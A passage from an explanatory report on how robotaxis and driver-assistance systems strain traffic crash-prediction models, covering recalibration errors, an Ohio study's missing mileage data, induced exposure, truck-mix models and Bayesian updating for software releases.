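The expected effect is also too small to detect. Waymo's cars drove about 0.02% of the miles in the four urban areas that IIHS studied. At an m of 0.36, that share would reduce two-vehicle crashes by 0.03%. Even if Waymo had done all of its driving in the first half of 2026 in those areas, its share of the miles would have been only about 0.3%.

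San Francisco itself has a higher share of self-driving cars, but its injury count would have to change by about 150, or 5%, between two years for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If injuries followed the same formula, self-driving cars would cause a change that large only if they made up roughly 4% of the city's traffic and replaced human driving rather than adding to it.

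## Which assumptions of existing crash models does a mixed fleet break?

Mixed traffic weakens five assumptions behind the crash models that road agencies use. Agencies recalibrate these models every few years by rescaling the predictions to match recent local crash counts. This corrects for gradual changes that are similar on every road, but not for the effects of robotaxis, which are concentrated in a few districts of a few cities. The resulting errors are still negligible on most roads. If self-driving cars made up a fifth of traffic in some districts, the errors could mislead an agency about which roads are dangerous and which treatments work.

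| Assumption | How a mixed fleet breaks it | Does recalibration repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle-mile carries the same risk whoever drives | Self-driving cars and people crash at different rates | Only if the share of self-driving cars is similar everywhere |
| The past predicts the near future | Fleets grow, change software or leave | Yes, but late |
| Crashes at different sites are independent | One fault can raise risk at many sites at once | It corrects the average afterward, not the uncertainty |
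| Crash modification factors carry over | Sensors don't perceive a road as people do | No |
| A reported crash always means the same thing | Companies report crashes that people don't | Yes, but it hides whether safety changed |

### The same risk for every mile

The Highway Safety Manual's 2010 equation for rural two-lane roads applies a rate of 0.732 crashes per million vehicle-miles, regardless of who is driving. But *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents*, an actuarial paper, notes that data typically don't fit the assumption that everyone in a group has the same accident rate. A road agency can ignore differences between drivers as long as each road carries a similar mix of them from year to year.

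Suppose self-driving cars take over 20% of the miles on a road and crash at 0.32 times the human rate, as Waymo's cars did in the IIHS study. Expected crashes become

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.864

of their old level. On the example road with 10,000 vehicles a day, they fall from 2.67 a year to 2.31. (Waymo's ratio comes from city streets, so this is only an illustration.) The calculation also assumes that human drivers crash with one another and with everyone else as often as before. If they crash less because some of the cars they meet are safer, the reduction is larger. The encounter formula, with m at 0.36 and a at 0.2, gives a 24% reduction in two-vehicle crashes.

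If every road in a state had the same 20% share, the agency could multiply all its predictions by 0.864, but it might have trouble measuring that factor. A calibration sample with the Manual's minimum of 100 crashes a year has a random error of about 10%, so the factor could easily come out at 0.77 or 0.96. A larger sample would reduce the error but take more work to collect. Road Safety Prediction's *Guidelines for Using Crash Prediction Models* describes national calibration guidelines meant to balance that work against the reliability of the result.

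### One factor for a whole state

A single statewide factor fails when self-driving cars are concentrated in some districts. For example, a state might have ten districts, each with 1,000 predicted crashes a year. Self-driving cars reach a 20% share in two of them and are absent from the other eight.

| | Each of the 2 robotaxi districts | Each of the 8 other districts | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
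| Old prediction | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual crashes | 864 | 1,000 | 9,728 |
| Prediction after recalibration (factor 0.973) | 973 | 973 | 9,728 |
| Error | 13% too high | 3% too low | None |

The recalibrated model predicts the statewide total exactly but gets every district wrong. These errors would mislead the agency when it screens its network for dangerous sites. A street in a robotaxi district might have a hidden driveway that raises its crashes by 10%. It would still have 2% fewer crashes than the model predicts, so the agency would pass over it. Ordinary streets elsewhere would look slightly dangerous.

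A separate factor for each district would remove most of this error, and large cities have enough crashes to calculate one. But robotaxis also make up a larger share of traffic on busy streets within a district. Suppose one street carries 10,000 vehicles a day, none of them self-driving, and another carries 20,000, of which 20% are self-driving. If crashes would otherwise be proportional to traffic, the busier street has 2 × 0.864 = 1.73 times as many. In a regression without a term for the self-driving share, this difference will appear as an effect of traffic volume, with an exponent of 0.79 instead of 1. Engineers may then conclude that busy streets are inherently safer per vehicle.

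Statisticians call the effect of such missing information unobserved heterogeneity. *Unobserved Heterogeneity and the Statistical Analysis of Highway Accident Data* (Mannering, Shankar and Bhat, 2016) discusses it at length. Methods that address it can allow for unexplained variation between roads, but an agency can't use them to determine whether self-driving cars are the reason for it.

### Credit for a useless treatment

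The same clustering can distort studies of road treatments. Suppose a city installs a new kind of sign on downtown streets, and the sign does nothing. Over the same period, self-driving cars replace human-driven cars for 20% of the miles driven there. The researchers use comparison streets in the suburbs, where there are no self-driving cars, to estimate how many crashes the downtown streets would have had without the sign. The downtown streets have 0.864 times the expected number of crashes, and the researchers credit the sign with a 14% reduction.

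A larger study wouldn't correct this error and would make it look more certain. Roughly ten roads like the example road would have about 180 expected crashes in seven years, enough to give the false effect an even chance of being statistically significant. The researchers could then publish a crash modification factor of 0.86, and other agencies would spend money on the sign.

The same factor of 0.864 distorts the estimates for treatments that do have an effect. A treatment that reduces crashes by 6% would appear to reduce them by 19%, because 0.94 × 0.864 is 0.81, and one that increases crashes by 10% would appear to reduce them by 5%. If the self-driving cars were on the comparison streets instead, a treatment with no effect would appear to increase crashes by 16%.

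Statewide recalibration hardly helps. With the factor of 0.973 from the ten-district example, the useless sign still appears to reduce crashes by 11%. The researchers need comparison streets with the same share of self-driving cars. To find them, they need to know how many miles self-driving cars travel on each street, but companies don't publish mileage in that detail.

### Drift and sudden steps

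Before robotaxis were common, researchers were already arguing about whether crash models stay valid over time. In *Temporal instability and the analysis of highway accident data*, Mannering (2018) pointed out that nearly all statistical work on crashes assumes that a model's parameters stay the same from year to year. He argued that they may not, partly because people's behavior changes.

Some researchers have responded with models whose coefficients can change between years, while others still assume constant coefficients. *Connecting tradition with modernity* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review of crash research, lists neglect of temporal instability as a weakness of recent models of injury severity. Lause's (2019) master's thesis, *Adapting Crash Modification Factors for the Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Environment*, quotes Mannering's warning but also says that a treatment's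 performance generally doesn't change much over time. Few researchers have tested this by predicting crashes several years ahead and then comparing the predictions with the actual counts.

Recalibration is enough if only the overall level of crashes changes. Mannering objects that the coefficients may change too. If narrow lanes become less dangerous relative to wide ones, for instance, no single multiplier can correct the predictions for both.

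Human driving usually changes gradually, because habits are slow to shift and owners take years to replace their cars, but it can also change suddenly. The US traffic death rate rose 21% in one year, from 1.11 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, according to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) by TRIP, a transportation research group. TRIP links the increase to the pandemic. By 2025 the rate had fallen to 1.10.

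Software makes jumps in the number of crashes more likely, because a company can change how thousands of cars drive within weeks. In a city where self-driving cars drive 20% of the miles and crash at 0.32 times the human rate, an update that halved their crash rate would reduce total crashes by about 4%. A faulty update that doubled it would increase the total by 7%. If a regulator suspended the fleet and people drove those miles instead, total crashes would rise by 16%. Suspensions have already affected Cruise in San Francisco, Baidu in Wuhan and Waymo on California's freeways.

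An agency that averages five years of crashes would be slow to detect any of this. If the 20% share arrived all at once at the start of the fourth year, the five-year average would still be 9% above the current level. The empirical Bayes estimate doesn't solve the problem on a busy road, because it gives most of the weight to the same five-year record.

*Markov switching negative binomial models* (2008) accounts for sudden changes by letting crash frequency switch between a safer state and a less safe one. The safer state was more common and was associated with better weather. This works for weather because rain and sunshine recur, so the data include plenty of both. A new software release has no earlier crash record from which to estimate its risk, and the old release seldom comes back. An agency could at least mark the date of each software change in its crash data, but recall filings cover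 only the releases that went wrong or fixed a defect.

### Shared faults at separate sites

Standard crash models assume that, after accounting for each site's features, a bad year at one intersection doesn't change the odds of a bad year at another. Under that assumption, chance variation mostly cancels out across a large network. If a city expects 10,000 crashes a year, the total should vary by about 100 from chance alone.

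A software fault can affect every site where the cars drive, so its effects don't cancel out. Suppose self-driving cars make up 20% of that city's traffic, and a fault doubles their crash rate for a year. They would add about 640 crashes for every 10,000 that human drivers alone would have had. The overdispersion parameter doesn't cover this, because it describes differences that arise independently at each site. The margins of error from a model fitted to that year would be much too narrow, for the same reason that shared faults raise the variance of a fleet's daily failures.

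A software fault could also affect only sites with a certain feature. If the software misread one layout of cones, crashes would increase wherever contractors used that layout, and an analyst might blame the layout. The apparent danger would disappear once an update fixed the fault.

Human drivers also share shocks, such as snowstorms and the pandemic, so the assumption was always approximate. Analysts account for a shock by adding a term for the year or by using comparison sites that also experienced it. Both methods work for software faults if the comparison sites have the same cars, but neither can predict the next fault. So far the problem is mostly theoretical for crash counts, because Waymo's known fleet-wide faults have led to many traffic violations but very few collisions.

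### Signs, lighting and rumble strips

Many road treatments work by helping people notice something. According to the National Academies, the human factors chapter in the Manual's second edition describes the road as a way to communicate with its users, and the designer's job as giving them the right message at the right time. A self-driving car may not need the message, or may need it in another form.

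| Feature | How it helps a human driver | Likely effect on a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Rumble strips | Noise and vibration alert a drowsy or distracted driver | Little, because the system doesn't doze |
| Lighting | The driver sees hazards sooner | Helps cameras, but not lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light |
| Lane markings | Show where the lane goes | Useful to systems that follow the markings with cameras |
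| Lane width | Leaves room for steering errors | Less important, until the lane is too narrow for the system to work |
| Banked curves | Reduce the sideways grip the tires need | The same at the same speed |

These are mostly engineering judgments, because researchers have hardly measured such effects. Lause found that none of the more than 7,000 entries in the federal database of crash modification factors directly addressed connected or automated vehicles.

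He gives the example of rumble strips that prevent 40% of run-off-road crashes. If half of all cars can track their lane without help, he argues, the strips benefit only the other half, so an agency shouldn't count the full benefit of both the strips and lane tracking. Suppose a road had 100 of these crashes and the lane-tracking cars never ran off it. Lane tracking would prevent 50, and the strips would prevent 20 of the remaining 50, for a total of 70. Adding the two separate benefits would give 90.

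Lause is right about double counting, but the modification factor stays at 0.60 in this example, whereas he concludes that it must move toward 1. The strips still prevent 40% of the remaining crashes because all of those crashes involve human drivers. An agency gets the right answer by applying the old factor to an up-to-date crash prediction.

The factor does change if self-driving cars sometimes run off the road and the strips don't help them. With a 20% share of self-driving cars that crash at 0.32 times the human rate, the road would have 86.4 crashes without strips and 54.4 with them. The factor rises only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63, but the number of crashes prevented falls by a fifth, from 40 to 32. That number matters more to an agency deciding whether the strips are worth their cost.

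Lause's formula multiplies the old factor by one plus the market share of each level of automation, up to a limit of 1, and then averages across the levels. This makes the strips' effect on a self-driving car depend on how many other self-driving cars exist, though there is no physical reason it should. His formula for lane markings has the same flaw, except that it lowers the factor as automation spreads. It starts from a published relationship in which repainting markings to reflect four times as much light gives a factor of 0.73. Good markings may well matter more to automated cars, but he assumes how much more.

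Recalibration can't correct a wrong crash modification factor, because it multiplies every prediction by the same number. To estimate new factors, agencies would need before-and-after studies on roads with many self-driving cars, and very few such roads exist.

### What counts as a crash

Crash models predict the crashes that reach police records. About 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes never reach those records, according to a federal estimate that Waymo's researchers cite. Robotaxi companies have cameras on every car and must by law report many collisions to regulators, so police may hear about a larger share of their crashes.

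In the extreme case, police would record every minor robotaxi crash but only 40% of human drivers' minor crashes. A robotaxi fleet with 0.32 times the human rate of minor crashes would then appear in police records to have 0.8 times the human rate. At a 20% robotaxi share, recorded minor crashes would fall by only 4%, while actual minor crashes would fall by 14%. The real distortion is probably smaller, since IIHS found signs of police involvement in only 68% of the robotaxi crashes it was sure people would report.

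Recalibration handles changes in crash reporting well if the agency only wants to predict how many reports it will receive, because the calibration factor already reflects local reporting habits. But the factor then combines changes in safety with changes in reporting, and the agency can't separate them unless crash reports show whether an automated system was driving. The Upper Great Plains Transportation Institute's *Research Provides Roadmap for CAV Crash Reporting and Safe CAV Deployment* (2024) describes research at Utah State University that recommends uniform reporting forms for all states.

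The Manual's fixed proportions for crash types would probably change little in a mixed fleet. Front-to-rear collisions make up 43% of Waymo's airbag crashes, compared with 13% of those expected from human drivers. But in a city where such cars had a 20% share, the overall proportion of front-to-rear collisions would rise only from about 13% to 15%, because the cars contribute so few crashes of any kind. The proportions for severity are less certain, because an empty robotaxi has no occupants who could be injured.

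### Do the errors matter yet?

On nearly all roads, a mixed fleet doesn't break any assumptions of existing crash models. TRIP's figures for deaths and death rates imply that Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. At their pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, or one mile in every 17,000. Even if they never crashed, the effect on national totals would be far too small to detect with any model. A fleet with Waymo's crash rate would need to do about 31% of all driving to reduce crashes by the same percentage as the pandemic's increase in the death rate.

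Differences between roads still affect crash risk much more than self-driving cars do. On a rural two-lane road, five times as much traffic means five times as many predicted crashes, and 10-foot lanes add about 17%. If two streets have the same share of self-driving cars, leaving that share out of the model doesn't change which street is predicted to be more dangerous.

One argument for keeping the existing models is that recalibration has handled new vehicle technology before. Airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, spread over many years as people replaced their cars. Driver assistance is spreading in a similar way. Kilcarr (2026), in *AASHTO Safety Summit*, describes new safety technologies as gradually entering the North American market. Because people drive private cars almost everywhere, these technologies are also distributed more evenly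 across the road network than robotaxis are.

This argument is good for crash totals but weaker for individual road features. Stability control mainly prevents cars from skidding off the road, so it should have made curves less dangerous relative to straight roads. It became mandatory on new American cars only in the 2012 model year, yet for rural two-lane roads the Manual's second edition keeps the 2010 adjustment factors, including the one for curves, alongside its new base equations. Recalibration may have hidden an outdated curve factor without correcting it.

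The effect of driver assistance on the equations is also largely unmeasured. R-SEAT's *Development of Safety Performance Function Based on the Vehicle Automation Levels*, a research project that aims to measure it, describes existing studies as limited.

### The Highway Safety Manual's second edition

The second edition does not specifically address automated vehicles, judging by the National Academies' account of the draft. Its equations for rural roads, city streets, freeways and ramps have no term for self-driving cars or driver assistance. The only adjustment factors that involve automation are for enforcement equipment, such as speed cameras. The new chapters cover pedestrians and cyclists, crash prediction for whole areas, and ways of treating risky road features across a network before crashes occur.

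AASHTO originally planned to publish the second edition of the *Highway Safety Manual* in 2025. By August of that year, balloting on the text was complete and publication was due in spring 2026, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *HSM Implementation Pooled Fund Study Quarterly Report* (2025). The edition had apparently still not come out by mid-2026. FHWA's *HSM Implementation Pooled Fund Study Quarterly Report* (2026), which covers April to June, notes that a contractor updating a guide to the new methods had AASHTO's permission to use a working draft. Caltrans, California's transportation department, was also still preparing for publication in May, according to its *Highway Safety Manual 2nd Edition (HSM2) Implementation* (2026).

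The second edition of the textbook *Highway Safety Analytics and Modeling*, a companion to the Manual, already includes a section on estimating the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (TTI, 2026).

The team that prepared the Manual's draft also listed dozens of topics for future research. None of them is automated vehicles, but a few would still help. The National Academies call for research on how long a crash modification factor remains valid, how underreporting affects predictions, and how to apply models to conditions outside the range of their data. FHWA's group of states has a separate project to improve calibration.

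Most of the Manual's equations still have no term for traffic speed, although speed plainly affects crashes. Researchers have been unable to isolate its effect with negative binomial regression because speed is correlated with many of the other variables. The share of self-driving cars will likely be hard to add to the equations for the same reason, since robotaxis concentrate on busy city streets that differ from other roads in many ways.

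## Can crash frequency models be rebuilt to include automation?

The statistical methods for adding automation to crash frequency models already exist, but most of the mileage data they need is missing. Without knowing how far each kind of vehicle drives, researchers can't tell whether one kind has few crashes because it is safe or because it is rare. A study of Ohio interstates reported in 2026 that cars with driver assistance have 54% fewer rear-end crashes. But the study had no mileage data for those cars, and its crash data could look the same if driver assistance had no effect.

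### A rate for each kind of vehicle

The basic repair is to give each kind of vehicle its own exposure and its own crash rate. Suppose vehicles drive 10 million miles a year on a group of city streets, and self-driving cars account for 2 million of them. With the rates that IIHS found for human drivers and Waymo, the number of crashed vehicles to expect is

8 × 4.06 + 2 × 1.28 = 32.5 + 2.6 ≈ 35 a year,

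compared with about 41 if people did all the driving.

This calculation counts vehicles rather than collisions because a collision between a self-driving car and a human-driven car belongs to both groups. A model that predicts two-vehicle collisions needs three counts, one for each pairing of vehicle types, and the encounter-mixing formula gives the exposure for each.

A simpler option is to add the share of self-driving vehicles to the existing equation as a variable. Police reports then wouldn't have to record whether a person or an automated system was driving, but the model would need far more data than one that counts self-driving vehicles' crashes separately. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars drove too few of the miles to visibly change the crash totals, but the 64 crashes involving them were enough to show that their crash rate was lower. The drawback of separate counts is that a self-driving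 car can cause or prevent a collision between two other vehicles, and only the total would reflect that.

### Two counts on the same road

Crashes of both kinds happen on the same roads, so a hidden driveway or a badly drained curve should raise both counts. A correlated bivariate negative binomial model allows for this. For each road segment, let Y_A be the number of crashes that involve an automated vehicle and Y_N the number that don't. Each count has a negative binomial distribution, with averages μ_A and μ_N and overdispersion parameters k_A and k_N. The averages come from two equations:

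ln μ_A = ln E_A + a_A + b_A · x + ε_A

ln μ_N = ln E_N + a_N + b_N · x + ε_N

E_A and E_N are the exposures. The constants a_A and a_N set the basic crash rates, and x is the list of recorded road features, such as median type. Each equation has its own coefficients, b_A and b_N, so a feature can affect one kind of crash more than the other.

The last terms, ε_A and ε_N, represent what the database leaves out. If ε_A is 0.2 on a segment, the average number of automated-vehicle crashes there is 22% higher than expected from its recorded features. The model assumes that each pair of values comes from a bivariate normal distribution with means of zero, standard deviations σ_A and σ_N, and covariance ρ × σ_A × σ_N. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two hidden effects move together. If ρ is near 1, a segment's many human crashes help to estimate its risk for automated vehicles, even if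 those have crashed there only once or twice. The parameters k_A and k_N account for any remaining scatter.

### The Ohio study

Kidando, Kitali and Ngereza (2026), in *Development of Safety Performance Function Based on Vehicle Automation Levels*, fitted a crash frequency model that includes vehicle automation levels to 32,670 rear-end crashes on eight Ohio interstates from 2017 to 2023. They divided the roads into 969 segments averaging 1.3 miles and looked up the crashed vehicles' identification numbers in a federal database to find out what equipment each vehicle had.

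A crash went into the driver-assistance group if at least one vehicle had any of six systems, including automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning and adaptive cruise control. That group had 10,199 crashes, or 31% of the total. The other 22,471 involved only vehicles with none of the six systems.

The researchers compared the correlated model with one that treated the hidden effects as independent:

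| Measure of fit | With driver assistance: correlated | With driver assistance: independent | Without: correlated | Without: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (crashes per segment) | 1.93 | 3.24 | 3.28 | 5.17 |
| Mean squared error | 9.8 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 75.7 |
| R² | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The correlated model fits better on every measure. Both models fit very well, partly because each segment has its own hidden effects, which can absorb much of the gap between the prediction and the count. Predicting crashes on segments not used to fit the model would be a harder test, but Kidando and colleagues don't report one. They also don't compare their predictions with those of the Highway Safety Manual's equations, although that comparison was one of the project's aims.

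The estimated correlation between the hidden effects is 0.997, and the recorded features also affect both kinds of crash similarly. Doubling the traffic per lane multiplies each kind by about 2.7. Segments with the highest speed limits have 87% fewer crashes of each kind than segments with the lowest, probably because fast interstates are straighter and less congested.

Crashes involving driver assistance were therefore close to a fixed fraction of all rear-end crashes throughout the network. This would happen if equipped cars made up a similar share of traffic everywhere, whether or not the equipment prevented crashes. This nearly fixed fraction also means an agency would gain little from separate equations on these roads, since multiplying one equation's prediction by a constant would nearly match the other's.

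The one difference Kidando and colleagues see is that rigid median barriers had a statistically significant association with more crashes only in the group without driver assistance. They take this as a sign that tight roads are harder for those cars. But the two coefficients, 0.30 and 0.20, have intervals that overlap almost entirely, so the data don't show that the effects differ.

### Does driver assistance explain the 54%?

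To measure the benefit of driver assistance, the researchers divided the model's expected number of crashes with equipped vehicles by its expected number without them. The ratio was 0.461 (95% interval 0.438 to 0.483), and they concluded that equipped vehicles have about 54% fewer rear-end crashes.

The raw counts give almost the same ratio (10,199 ÷ 22,471 = 0.454). Both equations use the same segment lengths and the same total traffic in place of E_A and E_N, so the model does not account for how many of the vehicles had driver assistance. Its ratio therefore compares numbers of crashes rather than crash rates. The narrow interval reflects uncertainty about those numbers but does not account for the missing mileage.

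Suppose that 17% of the vehicles on Ohio's interstates had driver assistance and that it had no effect at all. The chance that neither vehicle in a two-vehicle crash had it would be 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%. The other 31% of crashes would involve at least one equipped vehicle, which is the share that the study found. (Crashes of three or more vehicles would be even more likely to include one.)

A share of about 17% is plausible for those years. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, estimates how many registered US vehicles have front crash prevention, meaning a system that warns of a collision ahead or brakes to avoid it. The figure was about 13% in 2019, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020). It rose to 23% in 2021, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles*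 (2022), and to 32% in 2023, according to the 2024 update. If the equipment did nothing, the Ohio method would produce these results from two-vehicle crashes in each year:

| Year | Vehicles with front crash prevention | Crashes involving at least one | Ratio to other crashes | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13% | 24% | 0.32 | 68% reduction |
| 2021 | 23% | 41% | 0.69 | 31% reduction |
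| 2023 | 32% | 54% | 1.16 | 16% increase |

The same useless equipment would seem highly effective when it was rare and harmful once it was common. A low share of equipped vehicles itself makes the ratio low, yet Kidando and colleagues present that low share as a reason to trust their result, because the benefit appeared even at that level.

This doesn't show that driver assistance is useless, because nobody measured the share of cars in Ohio traffic that had it. National registrations are only a rough guide to that share, since new cars tend to be driven more than old ones. The study's list of systems is also broader than HLDI's, and optional equipment is hard to identify. A true share of 22% would differ by only five percentage points from the share that implies no effect, yet the same crash counts would then be consistent with equipment that halves a car's chance of hitting the vehicle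 ahead.

The driver-assistance group also includes crashes in which an old pickup rear-ends a car with automatic braking, even though automatic braking helps a car avoid hitting the vehicle in front. A better count would separate crashes in which the equipped car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit.

Any estimate of the effect requires exposure data for each level of automation. Kidando and colleagues understate this need when they suggest in their conclusion that such data could make the estimates "even more precise".

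### What mileage changes

Carmakers have supplied this kind of mileage for a different study, *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). The study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which pools data from carmakers and NHTSA. Nine manufacturers provided odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, from dealer visits or sent by the cars. Each company contributed one small SUV and one pickup model. The researchers matched the vehicles to their equipment and to police crash reports from 16 states.

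| | With automatic braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (billions) | 66.8 | 23.7 |
| Times the vehicle hit the one ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Times the vehicle behind hit it | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Striking crashes per million miles | 0.091 | 0.220 |

Vehicles with automatic braking were the striking vehicle in 58% fewer crashes per mile than vehicles without it, although their total count of such crashes was 17% higher. After adjusting for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, the estimated reduction per mile was 50% (95% interval 47 to 53%).

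That result makes a benefit in Ohio likely, but it describes one system and one role in a crash. Other systems have much smaller effects. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used equipment data on 98 million vehicles and found that automatic braking reduced striking crashes by 49%. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by about 9%. Lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect on cars running off the road; with lane keeping added, the reduction was about 5%. A crash model with a single term for "driver assistance" would average these different effects, so the terms need to match both the system and the type of crash.

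Neither study had data on whether a system was switched on at the time, so the estimates describe the effect of owning the equipment, including among drivers who turn it off. This may be the more useful figure for a road agency, which can estimate how many cars have a system more easily than how many drivers use it.

### Crashes as a substitute for mileage

The larger PARTS study had no mileage. It used induced exposure, the method that treats cars struck from behind as a sample of the traffic. The assumption is that automatic braking doesn't affect how often other drivers hit a car from behind. If so, these crashes can stand in for miles, and the effect of the equipment is

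(striking ÷ struck, with equipment) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without)

With the counts in the table, this is (6,104 ÷ 25,925) ÷ (5,213 ÷ 10,502), or 0.47, a reduction of 53%. After the same adjustments as before, the estimated reduction is 48%, close to the 50% estimated from mileage.

PARTS had both measures, so it could test the assumption. After adjustment, vehicles with automatic braking were struck from behind about 6% less often per mile (interval 1 to 10%). A second version of the analysis gave a wider interval that included zero. If the 6% is real, induced exposure slightly underestimates the miles that equipped vehicles drive and therefore understates their benefit. An error of that size hardly matters when the effect is about 50%, but it could hide most of the benefit of a system that prevents only 5% of crashes.

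The method suits self-driving cars badly because the automated system controls everything the car does, including when it brakes, how long it waits at a junction and where it stops for a passenger. All of these can affect how often someone hits the car. Scanlon and colleagues argue that it would be hard to find any type of crash whose frequency is in the same proportion to risk for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

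Waymo's record shows how large the error could be. In the IIHS data, other drivers rear-ended its cars at 0.60 times the rate for human-driven cars. An analyst who estimated Waymo's mileage from those crashes would get about 30 million miles instead of 50 million. Waymo's overall crash rate would then appear to be 47% below the human rate rather than 68%. If a fleet braked erratically and other drivers rear-ended its cars 50% more often than human-driven ones, the method would overestimate the fleet's mileage by 50%.

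Induced exposure therefore can't supply the E_A that a crash frequency model needs.

### Mileage on each road

Even odometer data are not enough for road agencies. A crash frequency model requires the miles that each kind of vehicle drove on each road segment, but an odometer records only how far a car went, not where.

Vehicle identification numbers can provide part of the answer. Matching them to registrations shows what share of a county's cars have a given system, and odometer readings can turn that into a share of miles. The readings can be infrequent, since PARTS found that estimates of a vehicle's year-end mileage were generally accurate to within 500 miles even with readings up to two years apart. This could work for driver assistance, which is spread widely across the road network, though commuters and trucks from elsewhere would make the county figures less accurate.

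Connected cars send their manufacturers data that can show which roads they used. Scanlon and colleagues cite research with General Motors vehicles as an example of how location data could reveal where and when people drive. Such data could also record whether a driver had switched on an automated system. Because detailed location trails can identify individuals, a manufacturer would do better to release total miles for each road instead. Connected cars are also mostly newer, and an agency would need to correct for that.

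Waymo has published its robotaxi mileage by map cell since late 2024. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, know of no other company that has released comparable data. Each cell covers about half a square mile and contains many streets, so the data can be used to compare neighborhoods but not individual streets. An agency could divide a cell's miles among its streets in proportion to their total traffic, but every street in the cell would then have the same estimated share of self-driving cars. If robotaxis drive disproportionately on the busier streets, those estimates would be wrong, and the model couldn't reveal the error.

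Mandatory reporting would cover the other companies. NHTSA has declined to add mileage to its Standing General Order, and the monthly totals by location that IIHS wants would be enough to compare fleets but not streets. A rule designed for crash models would have to require miles by road segment, preferably divided by hour. Robotaxi companies always know where their cars are, so the obstacles are more likely to be cost, passengers' privacy and reluctance to show competitors where the business is than measurement.

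### What truck models show

Highway researchers have already rebuilt crash models to include trucks. The National Academies' *The Effect of Vehicle Mix on Crash Frequency and Crash Severity* (National Cooperative Highway Research Program Report 1103, 2024) presents new equations and a spreadsheet for using them. In this report, "vehicle mix" means the percentage of trucks and does not refer to automation.

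The researchers used data from seven states to build models for 24 types of road and intersection. One approach predicts the total number of crashes and then splits that total by severity. The other predicts each level of severity separately while allowing the counts to be correlated, much like the Ohio model. According to NCHRP's summary, the share of trucks had a significant influence for most types of road. The new models predicted crashes better than the Manual's on ordinary urban and rural roads and at intersections. The Manual's models did consistently better on most limited-access roads, which include interstates, so adding a relevant variable doesn't guarantee better predictions.

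Pervaz, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating the Influence of Vehicle Mix on Crash Frequency and Severity*, developed the approach further and tested it on sites that they had not used to fit the equations. For total crashes, the average errors at those sites were:

| Type of site | Manual's method | Total, then severity | Correlated severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban four-lane divided road | 13.6 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
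| Rural three-leg intersection with a stop sign | 1.80 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Rural four-leg intersection with stop signs | 3.04 | 2.33 | 2.27 |

Errors fell by a quarter to a third at the rural intersections, but one of the new models did worse than the old method on the urban roads. The new models also include other variables, such as differences between states, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the share of trucks.

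A coefficient for the share of self-driving cars could be misleading in the same way as the coefficients for trucks. On urban four-lane roads, each additional percentage point in the share of trucks was associated with about 2.6% fewer crashes. At rural three-leg intersections, each additional point on the main road was associated with about 1.2% more. Pervaz and colleagues suggest that people drive more carefully among trucks on the urban roads and that trucks obstruct the view at the intersections. Both explanations are possible, but roads with many trucks also differ from other roads in ways that the data don't record.

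Truck researchers also lacked exposure data. Where a state had no truck counts, they used induced exposure to estimate the truck share from crash records, for each type of road rather than each site. A single road has too few crashes for this method. The example road with 10,000 vehicles a day has only 0.38 rear-end collisions a year.

### Coefficients that vary

Pervaz and colleagues also tried random parameters, which let the effect of a variable differ between sites. The exponent on traffic is the same everywhere in an ordinary regression, but in their model for urban four-lane roads it averages 0.436, with a standard deviation of 0.061, so it lies between about 0.32 and 0.56 for most segments. The random-parameter models fitted better than the fixed-parameter ones for all three types of site, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. The researchers compared the models on the same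 data they had used to fit them, which is weaker evidence than a test at new sites.

If self-driving cars had changed the effect of traffic volume on some streets but not others, a model with random parameters would give suitably wider margins of error. But the model still couldn't predict what would happen when the cars reached a new district, unless their mileage was in the data.

### Keeping up with new software

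A model fitted to several years of crashes will average over many software releases. One remedy is to include the version as a predictor, so that each major release has its own crash rate. PARTS did something similar for driver assistance when it compared generations of automatic braking, and found that the systems reduced striking crashes by 44% in older vehicles and 53% in newer ones. Each of those generations had years on the road. Scanlon and colleagues ask how to measure individual versions of self-driving systems, which can differ in hardware as well as software.

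But each release has few crashes. At Waymo's recent pace, a release that the whole fleet used for two months would cover about 33 million miles and, at the crash rate IIHS found, have about 43 police-reportable crashes. Crashes would have to fall by about a third, or rise by about half, compared with an equally long previous release before chance became an unlikely explanation. Analysts could detect smaller changes only by grouping several releases together, and no single street would have enough crashes to show any change.

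Bayesian updating uses the evidence from earlier releases without treating it as fully current. The analyst starts with an estimate of the fleet's crash rate and revises it as miles and crashes accumulate. (Kidando and colleagues also used Bayesian methods, but to fit one model to all their data at once, starting from deliberately vague assumptions.) If the starting estimate is worth c crashes in m million miles, and the fleet then has y crashes in M million miles, the new estimate is

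(c + y) / (m + M)

Agencies already use the same arithmetic in empirical Bayes estimates for individual roads. As an invented example, an agency might start by assuming that robotaxis crash at the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, and give that assumption the weight of 5 million miles of driving, or 20.3 crashes. After Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles, the estimate would be 84.3 / 55, or 1.53 crashes per million miles.

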